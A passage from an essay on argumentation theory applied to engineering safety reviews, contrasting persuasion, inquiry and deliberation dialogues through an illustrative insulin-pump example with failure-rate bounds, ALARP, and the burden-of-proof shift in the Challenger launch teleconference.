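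Walton opposes setting such a burden at the start of a deliberation, even when the public could suffer serious harm. He thinks an opponent who alleges serious, irreversible harm must first offer at least a little evidence for it. The proponent must then provide evidence of safety, and how much depends on how serious and how likely the harm is and what benefits the action might bring. He is responding to critics who say that excessive precaution itself does damage. Their examples include a cholera outbreak that followed from fear of chlorinated water, and reluctance to reduce birth defects by adding folic acid to food because it might mask a vitamin deficiency.

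These are good reasons to count the harm that caution can do, but the rule works poorly for new devices. There may be no evidence that a new device is harmful because hardly anyone has used it. Walton's opponent would then have no evidence to offer, and the manufacturer would not have to show anything. Buhl and colleagues' presumption against unproven systems handles this case better. The two approaches can be combined if a regulator demands proof from the manufacturer before licensing a pump, and hospitals then deliberate about which licensed pump to use and how.

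### What participants may now raise

In a deliberation, a reviewer can suggest that the company make an inhaler instead, provided the group could choose that option, even though the same suggestion was irrelevant in a persuasion dialogue. Walton and colleagues list critical questions for any argument of the form "we have this goal, this action would achieve it, so we should do it". Participants can ask whether the goal conflicts with others, what alternative actions there are, which action is most efficient, whether the proposed one is practicable, and what else it would bring about.

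Asking for alternatives can spare a group from having to agree on which of two values matters more. In the insurance debate, no-fault insurance seemed to trade fairness for affordability, so people who ranked those values differently would have reached different conclusions. Walton and colleagues add a third option, encouraging competition between insurers, which might lower premiums without making good drivers subsidize bad ones. Safety reviewers who are arguing about how much risk a benefit is worth should first check whether another option offers the benefit with less risk.

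Participants may also point to benefits the group would give up. For example, patients who lose their pumps lose automatic dosing, and some may make mistakes with injections. These losses would be irrelevant in a persuasion dialogue about whether the pump is safe.

In deliberation, the harm from delay also matters. Walton describes a constant trade-off between deciding in time and deciding with better information. If the pumps keep failing at three a month, there will be about six more failures during a two-month battery test. Those failures may be worth accepting if the test could show that the hospital is about to buy the wrong battery, but not if the hospital would replace the batteries whatever the result.

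Finally, participants may speak for people who are absent. One of the pump's hazards is electrical interference with other medical equipment, and the patient in the next bed has no say in whether the hospital keeps the pumps. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the larger example of self-driving cars. Their passengers gain mobility, but cyclists and pedestrians may bear more of the risk, because the sensors of the time (2021) were worse than human drivers at detecting them. A fall in total accidents could hide this shift. In the theory of deliberation, a decision should take account of everyone it affects, yet only the participants confirm it. Absent groups therefore depend on somebody raising their interests, and it would be sensible to give a named person that job.

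When the parties weigh all these considerations, neither proof of safety nor the lack of it settles the decision. If nobody can show that the pump's risk is below the agreed limit, the hospital may still reasonably keep the pump because injections cause more overdoses. It may also choose a better pump over one that is adequately safe.

The consequences of a decision are still not evidence about the facts. Walton and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook fallacy, the argument that the United States had justice on its side in the Mexican war of 1848 because questioning this would comfort the country's enemies. That might be a reason to keep quiet, but it has no bearing on who was in the right. Similarly, "if we call the battery inadequate, 200 patients will lose their pumps" is a reason to think hard before withdrawing the pumps, but it is not evidence that the battery is adequate.

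### Risk-benefit arguments and ALARP

Some safety engineers already reason this way. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group sorts risks into three regions borrowed from clinical research: minimal risks, which are broadly acceptable, risks somewhat above the minimum, and excessive risks. For the middle region, the group wants an argument that the benefits justify the risk.

Engineers should use this argument only after trying to meet the safety requirements, if necessary by redesigning the system or changing how people use it. If they fail and the duty holder still wants to go ahead, the argument must show that the extra risk is not excessive. It must also show that the risk is either temporary, with a future improvement to offset it, or permanent but accompanied by other benefits.

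The working group suggests six parts for the argument:

1. Define the risk: what harm could occur, how severe and how likely it is, what controls exist, and how long the risk will last.
2. Explain why further reduction is not practicable, and record the options considered.
3. Describe the expected benefits.
4. Argue that the benefits justify the risk, including the weaknesses of the method of comparison, any counter-evidence, and why the chosen option is better than the others.
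5. Say how people will monitor the risk and what would trigger further action.
6. Recommend acceptance or rejection.

If the new batteries will take six weeks to arrive, the hospital could use this outline to argue for keeping the pumps in use until then. It would have to say how confident it is in the delivery date and how many more failures would make it withdraw the pumps early.

Most of this would fit into the consider and recommend stages of a deliberation, but the timing fits less well. The working group expects the risk-benefit argument to be among the last parts of a safety case that engineers write before deployment. By then the developer has usually spent its money on one design, and the "alternatives" may be options that nobody seriously intends to take. Reviewers should ask whether and when the developer considered the other options.

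The working group treats the British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) as a special case of weighing risk against benefit. The duty holder compares a risk with the time, effort and cost of reducing it, but can normally reject a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. If new batteries cost £8,000 and would prevent harm valued at £5,000, a plain comparison of costs and benefits would go against them, but under ALARP the hospital should probably still buy them. ALARP is therefore stricter than the best-choice standard, under which the hospital could keep the old batteries if they were even slightly better overall.

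ALARP can appear in both deliberation and persuasion dialogues. A manufacturer's engineers deliberate when they decide which precautions to build into the pump. When the manufacturer later has to convince a regulator that no reasonable precaution is missing, it defends the outcome of that deliberation in a persuasion dialogue.

Risks and benefits are easiest to compare when both are measured in the same units. The working group cites an early American estimate that airbags had saved 4,000 car occupants and killed 60 who would otherwise have survived, or about 67 lives saved for each one lost. Before a crash, every occupant both stands to gain from the airbag and runs the risk of being killed by it.

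A company that runs small airports in remote parts of Scotland installed a system for switching on runway lights remotely, so that medical flights can land outside opening hours. The system saves several lives a year, but some of its failures could cause a crash, and the benefits and risks fall on different people. The operation is approved on the basis that it should prevent more deaths than it causes.

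### A deliberation model in the clinic

Medicine provides some evidence about whether people deliberate in the way the model describes. *Applying a deliberation model to the analysis of consultations in haemophilia* (Lamiani, Bigi and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the 30 consultations that Walton reports. It identifies 43 deliberation dialogues in 24 of these check-ups. Twenty-two were complete, meaning that someone stated the problem clearly, both doctor and patient took part in the argument, and the patient explicitly committed to a decision. The other 21 had a missing or one-sided argumentation stage, no closing stage, or both.

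Walton reproduces one of the conversations, in which a doctor urges a patient with hepatitis to start treatment. The patient feels well and has always avoided medicines. The doctor explains that the virus can go 30 years without causing symptoms, puts the chance of success at 80%, and promises that they can stop if the side effects are too severe. The patient agrees to start.

Under Atkinson and colleagues' test, this exchange looks more like persuasion about an action, because the doctor backed the treatment from the start and the patient had said no. If many of the 43 dialogues were similar, Lamiani and colleagues were counting something broader than strict deliberation. Their figures also describe how the conversations ran, and a complete deliberation does not necessarily lead to a good decision.

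*Communication Skills for Patient Engagement* explains that deliberation suits medical encounters because people usually deliberate when there is no compelling objective way to deal with a problem and they must discuss their reasons for preferring one solution. Safety reviews often meet that condition. But a patient in a consultation receives most of the benefit, runs most of the risk and can refuse, whereas the system under review may endanger people who have no chance to refuse it, such as a cyclist near a self-driving car or a patient in the next hospital bed.

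The study's most useful lesson for safety review is probably that deliberations can easily end without being completed. Many of them did, even with only two people in the room, some because the patient never committed to anything. A review meeting with a dozen participants could easily end the same way, with everyone assuming that somebody else will order the batteries. The topic also often shifted during a visit as new problems came up. Walton regards this as normal in deliberation, whereas a persuasion dialogue should keep to its original claim. A safety board may therefore be right to move from batteries to alarms, but it needs to finish with the batteries first.

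### Can benefits buy out safety?

The main objection to weighing benefits against risks is that a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk. The Scottish runway lights show how serious this objection is. Suppose, for illustration, that the lights save three lives a year and that a crash would kill five people. The lights would then prevent more deaths than they caused as long as they caused fewer than 0.6 crashes a year, or one every 20 months. Nobody would accept an airport with crashes that frequent, and flight crews would be right to refuse to land there.

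The natural reply is to set a minimum level of safety before comparing options, and to reject any option below it. The eight-stage model allows this, because participants discuss limits on possible actions at the inform stage. Walton and colleagues also give a reason for such limits. They think some risks are too great to run for a small benefit, however unlikely the harm, and that adding up expected costs and benefits represents this badly.

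Whether the reply works depends on who controls the minimum. At the revise stage participants may change the limits they started with, and they will be most tempted to do so when an attractive option fails to meet them. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group prefers an alternative solution where a risk is excessive, but lets the duty holder accept the risk for the sake of the benefit. A minimum that the deliberating group can lower does not bind it, so a minimum protects people much better if a regulator sets it and the group cannot change it.

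The minimum should also apply to each person at risk. A limit on the chance of a crash per landing prevents the number of patients saved from outweighing the danger to a flight crew, which a limit on total deaths would allow. The minimum should also cover every option, including doing nothing. If a hospital holds new pumps to a strict limit but never checks its old ones, it may end up keeping the more dangerous pumps. When no option reaches the minimum, the group has to choose the least bad one, but it should treat that choice as temporary and keep looking for something better.

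Benefits can weaken safety in a less obvious way, by lowering the standard of proof. Walton lets the amount of safety evidence required depend partly on the benefits of the action. On the natural reading, a manufacturer with a very useful pump could need less evidence that it is safe. A limit on risk does not prevent this, because the group might accept a weak argument that the pump meets the limit. The regulator therefore has to set how sure the group must be as well as how low the risk must be. The participants should also settle whether an option meets the limit, by inquiry or persuasion, before they weigh benefits.

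With these conditions the reply is convincing. Somebody still had to weigh costs and benefits when choosing the minimum, but they did so before they knew whose product would fail.

### Deliberation is not bargaining

Deliberation differs from negotiation, though the two can look alike when people weigh costs and benefits together. Participants in a deliberation judge proposals by standards that may go against their own interests, whereas each party to a negotiation tries to get the best deal for itself. The best option for the group may not be the best for any single member. For example, the hospital's finance manager might recommend new batteries even though they will wreck this year's budget.

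The same fact can be used to deliberate or to negotiate. Suppose a manufacturer mentions that it can supply new batteries at half price. It is contributing to the deliberation if it is telling the group what replacement would cost. But if it offers the discount on condition that the hospital stops reporting power failures, it is negotiating, and asking the hospital to trade away something that belongs to the patients.

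Deliberation also differs from negotiation in requiring participants to share their goals, preferences and information, whereas a negotiator often does better by hiding how badly they want a deal. A manufacturer that admits its batteries will soon be obsolete weakens its bargaining position, so the admission is fairly good evidence that it is deliberating.

The parties can still negotiate once they know what they want to do. Walton repeats a standard example in which two agents work out that they need a hammer and a nail to hang a picture, then negotiate over who will fetch which. The hospital and the manufacturer can similarly bargain over who pays for the new batteries. They should not bargain over how many power failures are acceptable, because the patients who would suffer them have no part in the negotiation.

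## The same evidence under three kinds of review: a worked example

The insulin pump example shows how much can depend on the kind of dialogue when the evidence stays the same. The figures are invented for illustration and would be terrible for a real pump.

A manufacturer reports 1,000 patient-hours of testing in which its pump gave no dangerous dose. The reviewer has already accepted its evidence on every hazard except dosing. For dosing, they agreed at the start that the reviewer would accept the pump if the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous doses was below 0.004 per hour. The manufacturer also has a log of another 40 hours of testing, during which the pump gave one dangerous dose. Nobody has asked about this log. The treatment patients use now gives dangerous doses at a rate of 0.01 per hour.

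The calculations assume that the pump fails at a constant rate λ, so that it is no more likely to fail in its first hour than in its last. They also assume that both tests used the same design under the same conditions. The number of dangerous doses in *T* hours then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*T*. The upper bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing as few dangerous doses as were observed, or fewer.

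- With no dangerous dose, e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = −ln(0.05) = 2.996.
- With one dangerous dose, e^(−λ*T*)(1 + λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = 4.744.

Dividing by the number of hours gives the bounds.

| Evidence | Hours | Dangerous doses | Upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported test | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| Both tests together | 1,040 | 1 | 0.0046 |
| The 40-hour log alone | 40 | 1 | 0.12 |

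### Persuasion: one question decides the outcome

The reported test gives a bound of 0.0030, which meets the criterion. The rules of persuasion require a reviewer with no further objection to concede. They do not require the manufacturer to mention the 40-hour log, and *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* even advises persuaders to conceal harmful facts in some situations.

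The reviewer might feel uneasy about a test with no failures. Yuan and Kelly explain that testers need a reasonably large number of failures to measure reliability accurately. A test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. But this reviewer already agreed to accept an upper bound, so it is too late to ask for a more accurate measurement.

The outcome therefore depends on what the reviewer asks. If the reviewer asks "Did the pump give a dangerous dose in the 1,000-hour test?", the manufacturer can truthfully answer "no", and the pump is licensed. If the reviewer asks "How many hours has this pump run in total, and what happened?", the manufacturer discloses the log. The bound then rises to 0.0046, the manufacturer no longer meets the criterion, and the reviewer can refuse the licence. The manufacturer cannot avoid this by lying, because Atkinson and her co-authors allow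 a speaker to claim only what follows from its own knowledge and commitments, and treat a lie as a misuse of the move.

A manufacturer that did this in the United States could be in trouble even if nobody asked the question. The eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, includes rules on premarket approval, the route to market for many high-risk devices. Under those rules, an omission that would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about a device's safety may count as a false statement of material fact, even if nobody meant to mislead. Reporting 1,000 clean hours without the 40-hour log seems to fit that description.

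Another route, premarket notification, is for devices similar to ones already on sale. The eCFR's *Information required in a premarket notification submission* requires the submitter to state that, to the best of its knowledge, it has omitted no material fact. The regulator can also request further information needed for its decision, and treats the submission as withdrawn if the information does not arrive within 30 days. This gives the regulator's questions more force than they would have in a bare persuasion dialogue.

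American device review is therefore not pure persuasion. The manufacturer still has to persuade the regulator, but it also has a duty of disclosure, which the dialogue model does not include.

### Inquiry: the evidence does not settle the question

In an inquiry, the manufacturer must share the 40-hour log without waiting for a question. By Black and Hunter's benchmark, the result should match what a single agent would conclude from all 1,040 hours and the one dangerous dose. The bound is then 4.744/1,040, or about 0.0046.

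The participants have therefore neither proved nor disproved that the rate is below 0.004. To disprove it at the same level of confidence, they would need a *lower* bound above 0.004, which would take at least nine dangerous doses in 1,040 hours. One dangerous dose gives a lower bound of only 0.00005. The verdict is that the question remains open, although the best single estimate of the rate, 1/1,040 or about 0.001, is well within the limit.

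More testing might settle it. With one dangerous dose on record, the pump needs about 1,186 hours of testing (4.744/0.004) to bring the bound down to the limit. That means 146 more hours without another dangerous dose. If the best estimate is right, the chance of this is 87%.

The participants should be careful about extending a test that has narrowly missed its target. Suppose they had planned 1,040 hours from the start, with the option of adding 146 if they saw exactly one dangerous dose. A pump whose true rate was exactly 0.004 would pass about 5.2% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that the standard of proof allows. This hardly matters for one extension, but a manufacturer that could keep extending the test until it passed would have a much better chance of getting a bad pump through. The participants should agree on any extensions before they see the results.

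The assumption that both tests took place under the same conditions is a bigger problem. If the pump fails at the same constant rate in both, a single failure has only a 40/1,040 (3.8%) chance of falling in the short log. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the American standards institute, includes a formal check for such assumptions, the likelihood ratio test. An analyst divides the likelihood of the data under the assumption by their likelihood without it, using the best-fitting rates in each case. Here the ratio is also 40/1,040, so the test statistic, −2 ln(40/1,040), is about 6.5, well above the usual 95% cut-off of 3.84. One failure is very little evidence and the cut-off is only approximate, but the participants have good reason to doubt that the conditions were the same.

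They should find out what was different about those 40 hours. If the pump was running near a hospital scanner, its failure rate there could be far higher than 0.0046. The best estimate from the short log alone is 1/40, or 0.025 failures per hour, which is worse than the existing treatment. The participants would then need a separate claim about each setting.

The log could also be good news if it came first and the engineers found and fixed the fault before the longer test. NIST describes a prototype that failed ten times in 1,500 hours, including three times in the first 43, while a team traced each failure to its cause and changed the design. The probability of such a strong improvement by chance alone was only about 1.1%. If something similar happened with the pump, its failure rate was not constant, and the 1,000 clean hours are a better guide to the repaired pump than the pooled figure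 is. The manufacturer would have to show that the repair dealt with the cause.

In an inquiry, the reviewer has no reason to say that patients need the pump, nor does the manufacturer have any reason to say that testing is expensive. Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons (2001), in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues*, consider appeals to goals and preferences inappropriate in a search for the true answer to a factual question.

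### Deliberation: release, supervised release or a short delay

The manufacturer must share the log in a deliberation too, but the group has to decide what patients should use. It can consider costs, timing and the opportunities it would give up.

The existing treatment gives 0.01 dangerous doses per hour. The pump would give fewer than half as many, even at its upper bound of 0.0046. If the pooled figure is sound and the dangerous doses are equally severe, releasing the pump is better than keeping patients on the existing treatment.

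The group could also wait for the 146 hours of testing, which would take about 15 hours with ten pumps on test. If 100 patients were waiting, they could expect about 15 dangerous doses between them from their existing treatment in that time, compared with at most about seven from the pump. The delay would therefore lead to at least about eight extra dangerous doses.

Waiting would be worthwhile if the test could show that the pump was a bad choice. But the pump would have to fail six more times in the 146 hours for its upper bound to exceed 0.01. With fewer failures, the group could still be confident that the pump was better than the existing treatment. Waiting just to get the bound below 0.004 therefore doesn't seem worthwhile, but waiting to find out why the pump failed could be.

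Supervised release is a way to deal with the unexplained failure without making everyone wait. In an example from Hitchcock and colleagues about the possible health risks of mobile phones, one participant proposes banning sales and another proposes doing nothing. After they consider risk and cost, the first suggests limiting use, and someone objects that this would be impractical. The pump group might reach its compromise in the same way, and should expect the same objection. It would need to ask whether there are enough nurses to watch the patients and whether they could intervene before a dangerous dose did harm.

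If the answer to both questions is yes, supervised release seems the best of the three options. Twenty patients would accumulate 146 hours in a little over seven hours, and once somebody had identified the conditions that caused the failure, the hospital could keep the pump away from them. But the group should not automatically add these hours to those from the earlier tests, because a closely watched patient on a ward may use the pump differently from a patient at home.

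The recommendation also depends on who set the 0.004 limit. If the group set it, the group may revise it. If a regulator imposed it as a minimum, the group cannot release the pump just because the alternative is worse. It would have to ask the regulator for an exception, and could fairly point out that the existing treatment misses the limit by much more.

### What changed between the reviews

The persuasion and the inquiry differ because of the duty to disclose. If the 40-hour log had contained no failures, the pooled bound would have been 0.0029, and both reviews would have accepted the pump. If the manufacturer had volunteered the log in the persuasion dialogue, both reviews would have used 0.0046, and neither would have accepted the claim. The verdicts would still have different names, but this may not matter much in practice. The eCFR states that one purpose of premarket approval is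 to ensure the disapproval of devices not shown to be safe and effective, which covers both cases.

All three reviews use the same evidence and the same bound, but they differ in who sets the criterion and when. In a persuasion dialogue, the reviewer sets it, and here the reviewer committed to it before seeing the evidence. In an inquiry, the participants set it together before they collect the evidence. In a deliberation, they also set it together, but they may do so after seeing the results.

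A group that sets a criterion after seeing the evidence can learn from that evidence, but it can also cheat. Someone who knows that the pump's bound is 0.0046 could propose a limit of 0.005 only because the pump would meet it. The existing treatment's rate of 0.01 is a better basis for comparison because it is the rate patients face if the group does nothing, and nobody picked it to suit the pump.

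The table shows which of six challenges the other side must answer. The reviewer would usually raise the first four and the last, while the manufacturer would raise the cost of delay. When the challenge is that a safer rival exists, the persuasion rules in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* require opponents to concede once an option meets their own criteria, whether or not another option does too.

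The manufacturer's past record is the least clear-cut case. It is not direct evidence about this pump, but a reviewer who relies on the manufacturer's test reports can ask whether the manufacturer is a trustworthy source, as in the questions about expert opinion that Yuan and Kelly reproduce. Real applications include some of this information. In *PMA Application Contents*, its guidance on premarket approval, the American regulator FDA asks for a device's marketing history, including reported adverse experiences and any withdrawals for safety or effectiveness reasons.

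| Challenge | Persuasion | Inquiry | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have test data that you have not shown us." | Yes, if the reviewer asks; the manufacturer need not volunteer the data. | Yes, and the manufacturer should have shared the data unasked. | Yes; a group that lacks the facts may choose badly. |
| "Your hazard list is incomplete." | Yes; the claim that the pump is safe relies on the list. | Yes; a missing hazard could change the verdict. | Yes; a missing hazard could change the choice. |
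| "The limit should be 0.002, not 0.004." | No; the reviewer agreed to 0.004 at the start. | No; a new limit means a new claim and a new inquiry. | Yes; the group may revise its own criteria. |
| "Another company's design is safer." | No; the pump has to meet the limit, not beat its rivals. | No; a rival's safety is not evidence about this pump's failure rate. | Yes, if the group could choose the rival. |
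| "Patients will suffer if we wait." | No; their need does not show that the pump meets the limit. | No; their need does not change the failure rate. | Yes; waiting is one of the options. |
| "Your company has hidden failures before." | Yes, if the argument relies on the company's word. | Yes, where it affects how far to trust the data. | Yes; it also affects whether to trust promises about monitoring. |

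## When a review changes from one kind to another

"Patients will suffer if we wait" is a relevant argument in a deliberation about the insulin pump, but not in a persuasion dialogue about whether the pump is safe. A manufacturer losing the persuasion dialogue can therefore improve its position by turning the dialogue into a deliberation, perhaps without anyone noticing.

Walton calls a change from one type of dialogue to another a dialectical shift. Some shifts are embeddings, in which the second dialogue helps the first reach its goal. The two agents who wanted to hang a picture, for example, had to negotiate over the hammer and nail before they could carry out their plan. Walton's example of an illicit shift is a negotiation between a union and management that turns into a quarrel. The bitter attacks don't help the two sides agree on wages, and they may cause a strike.

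### How to tell a useful shift from an illicit one

Three questions help to sort shifts:

1. Does the second dialogue serve the goal of the first?
2. Do all the parties know about the change and accept it?
3. Does the exchange return to the first dialogue afterwards?

The first question comes from Walton's definition of embedding. The second comes from Walton and Macagno, who say both parties must agree on the goal of their interaction. The third distinguishes an embedding from a permanent change.

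Walton and Macagno give an example in which the answer to all three is yes. A homeowner has signed a fixed-price contract for a house with concrete foundations, but the contract does not say how deep they should be. The contractor suggests two feet, but the owner thinks five is more usual. The contractor then says he gave way on steel girders for the roof, so it is the owner's turn. The owner refuses to trade and asks what the government's standards are, how deep the neighbours' foundations go and how likely an earthquake is. The discussion has shifted from negotiation to information-seeking, and the negotiation can resume once they know how deep the foundations need to be.

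A shift can be harmless even if the participants never return to the original dialogue. People who have finished a negotiation may meet in a bar and argue about soccer, and a regulator can refuse a licence, close the review, and then invite the manufacturer to discuss a trial. A shift is illicit when the new dialogue blocks the goal of the old one, or when it replaces an unfinished dialogue without everyone's agreement. An illicit shift can happen openly, as when a union and management start insulting each other instead of negotiating.

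### Fallacies as hidden shifts

Walton uses shifts between types of dialogue to explain why some bad arguments look good. An argument may be reasonable in one type, and people may not notice that they have moved to another.

Threats are normal in negotiation, within limits. Walton and Macagno describe a union leader who, while arguing for a pay raise, mentions that angry workers may strike, with disastrous consequences for everyone. The president of the board replies that he would gladly pay, but that his colleagues would rather close the shop. Neither remark helps show whether the workers deserve a raise. The president has accepted the change from persuasion to negotiation by answering one threat with another.

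The argument that questioning the Mexican war would comfort the enemy also contains a hidden shift from persuasion about whether the war was just to deliberation about whether to question it.

This account is less clear for arguments from ignorance, which infer that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Walton and Macagno consider them reasonable in inquiry but fallacious in most deliberations. A year later, Macagno's *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (2008) gave deliberation as an example of where they can be reasonable. Someone who must choose and has no evidence of a skunk in the cabin may presume that there is none.

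Another of Macagno's examples suggests that the burden of proof matters more than the type of dialogue. A customer without a receipt claims that a dry cleaner lost her dress. The cleaner's books do not mention the dress, and the judge rules for the cleaner because the customer has to prove that she handed it over. She could not reasonably argue that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner cannot prove otherwise. Her argument and the judge's both appeal to a lack of proof in the same trial. Safety reviewers should therefore watch for changes in who has to prove what, even when the type of dialogue stays the same.

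### How people misread each other

Shifts can also happen by mistake. Macagno describes clashes, in which one party wrongly assumes that the other shares its goal. For example, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he answers, "Why should I?" He treats her offer as a claim that she must justify.

In a more serious example, a 63-year-old woman with peritonitis refuses an operation that she will probably die without. Her family tell the surgeon that they will blame him for her death if he does not operate. Macagno points out that this threat makes sense only if the decision depends on the surgeon's own interests. But the surgeon is trying to choose the right treatment for a patient who has not consented, and the threat does not help him do that.

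Similar misunderstandings can easily arise in a safety review. Suppose a reviewer says, "We have no problem with the battery." In an inquiry, the reviewer may be reporting what they have found so far. In a persuasion dialogue, they are conceding a premise, and in a negotiation, they may be accepting the battery in exchange for a louder alarm. A manufacturer that mistakes this bargain for a concession will think it has proved that the battery is adequate.

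### What each shift does to burdens and concessions

Walton and Macagno do not discuss safety reviews, but their account applies readily to the insulin pump.

An inquiry turns into persuasion when the people gathering evidence begin to defend a conclusion. Some of this is unavoidable. Walton and Macagno observe that someone who reaches a conclusion in an inquiry then tries to convince the others, whose objections are a good test of it. The shift does harm when the search for contrary evidence stops and nobody says so. The manufacturer may no longer feel obliged to volunteer a bad test result, while the reviewer, who believes the inquiry is still going on, does not think to ask for one.

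The burden of proof can also end up on the wrong party. Neither party to an inquiry has to prove alone that the pump is safe, so the manufacturer might say that the reviewer has not shown it to be dangerous. But once the review becomes persuasion, the manufacturer alone has to prove that the pump is safe. In return, the reviewer should not treat every doubt the manufacturer raised during the inquiry as an admission.

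A review shifts from persuasion to deliberation when a manufacturer cannot show that its pump meets the limit and argues instead that the existing treatment is worse. This may be true and important, but it does not show that the pump meets the limit. Walton and Macagno say that shifts from persuasion to deliberation are usually bad. If the reviewer accepts this one, the manufacturer no longer has to prove its safety claim and only has to show that the pump is better than the alternatives. Earlier concessions also matter more. The reviewer may have casually agreed that patients would find the pump convenient, because convenience had no bearing on safety, but that concession now counts in favour of release. It would be more honest to record that the manufacturer did not prove its claim, and then open a deliberation with people who have the authority to grant an exception.

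Deliberation often turns into persuasion after a decision. A board might choose supervised release as the least bad option, then ask an engineer to write a safety case arguing that the pump is acceptably safe. This is normal, because organizations have to justify their decisions to outsiders. But showing that the pump is acceptably safe may take much stronger evidence than the board needed to conclude that no other option was better, and the company has the burden of providing it. The company also should not hold people to options they mentioned while brainstorming.

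If the chair still calls the meeting a deliberation after management has made up its mind, people waste their time proposing alternatives that nobody will consider. One way to find out whether the decision is still open is to ask what new fact would change it.

Any review can turn into a negotiation, and conceding a point then no longer means accepting a claim about the pump. If the reviewer drops an objection to the battery in return for a louder alarm, the record will show the objection as closed, and later readers will assume that somebody answered it. The homeowner was right to refuse this kind of trade over the foundations.

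When a review turns into a quarrel, people stop trying to prove anything about the system. Macagno cites an airline whose union began portraying a cost-cutting chief executive as a devil. Negotiations broke down and the company went bankrupt. After a quarrel, participants in a review should return to the commitments they had before it.

### An inquiry inside a release decision

Changing the type of dialogue on purpose can rescue a stuck review. Suppose a release board is divided over the 40-hour test in which the pump gave a dangerous dose. Some members think a hospital scanner interfered with the pump, while others blame faulty test equipment. More debate will not settle this, but the board can pause its deliberation and ask two engineers, one trusted by each side, to find out whether the scanner caused the dangerous dose.

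The engineers should be free to answer yes, no or not settled, and they should not recommend whether to release the pump. The board should set a deadline and decide in advance what it will do with each answer. It might release the pump with a warning if the scanner was the cause, repair the test equipment and repeat the test if it was not, and keep the pump away from scanners if the cause is not settled. If all three answers would lead to the same choice, the board should not delay its decision for the inquiry.

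When the engineers report, the board returns to its decision and should not overstate what they found. "The scanner did not cause the failure" is a much narrower claim than "the pump is safe". The same care applies to smaller shifts within a review, such as when someone asks for a justification during a deliberation.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, and managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center discussed by teleconference whether the shuttle Challenger should launch the next morning. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings seal too slowly. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, later took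 testimony from both sides.

In a normal launch review, contractors have to convince NASA that their parts of the shuttle are ready, starting with a written certificate. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol argued against launching. Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. The engineer Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on the danger, and someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation.

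Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior vice president, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready" and that "the roles kind of switched". Boisjoly quoted a colleague's view that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe.

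Changing what the contractor must prove can change the launch decision even when the evidence stays the same. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a launch is safe, and let *s* be the standard of proof. If the contractor must prove that the launch is safe, the shuttle flies only if *p* ≥ *s*. If the contractor must prove that it is unsafe, the shuttle stays on the ground only if 1 − *p* ≥ *s*, or equivalently *p* ≤ 1 − *s*. With *s* = 0.95, any *p* between 0.05 and 0.95 stops the launch under the first rule and allows it under the second. A higher standard widens this range.

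Thiokol's managers were apparently somewhere in the middle, since they admitted that the data were inconclusive but recommended launching anyway. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, told Boisjoly he could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not.

Marshall's managers had some reason to ask Thiokol for proof. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project there, said that NASA had flown 24 times without a launch criterion for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. On this view, Thiokol had to support its new claim, just as Olga had to give reasons when she claimed that Paul's car was not safe. But a local burden to support an objection does not remove the global burden to show that the shuttle is ready. Nobody had proved that the joint would seal at 26°F, even if Thiokol could not prove that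 it would leak. Hardy had said that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could have stopped the launch just by repeating its recommendation.

Up to this point the review is still persuasion, with the burden of proof reversed. Mason's call for a "management decision" sounds more like deliberation, although he and Lund remembered an unemotional discussion of engineering facts that ended in a judgement call. Boisjoly accepted that managers may listen to engineers and then decide. The more serious problem is how the decision looked to people outside Thiokol. Stanley Reinartz of Marshall asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard the next morning that the issue had been resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

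A separate dispute that morning shows how easily people misread each other when they disagree about who has the burden of proof. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its representative testified that he had told NASA Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. If the contractor has to prove safety, Rockwell was saying no to the launch, but Arnold Aldrich, who led the meeting, took the statement as a reservation about a small added risk. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also found that NASA appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that launching was unsafe. That finding concerned only the ice, which did not cause the accident.

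The Commission had a simpler explanation for Thiokol's change of mind about the O-rings. It concluded that the company's managers gave in to Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Schedule pressure probably mattered too, since Mulloy acknowledged he may have complained about having to wait until April to launch.

The confusion over the burden of proof also does not explain why the joint was dangerous, and it would have done no harm if the joint had been sound. Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the joint for six flights in a row, and the officials responsible for the final decision did not know about the waivers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard.

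The reversed burden of proof helps to explain how experienced engineers and managers could call the evidence inconclusive and still think it reasonable to launch. This explanation depends heavily on Lund's account of his own reasoning, which he gave after the accident. Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. He also recalled that the private discussion covered tests in which O-rings had sealed even after engineers cut large pieces out of them.

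### The Nimrod safety case

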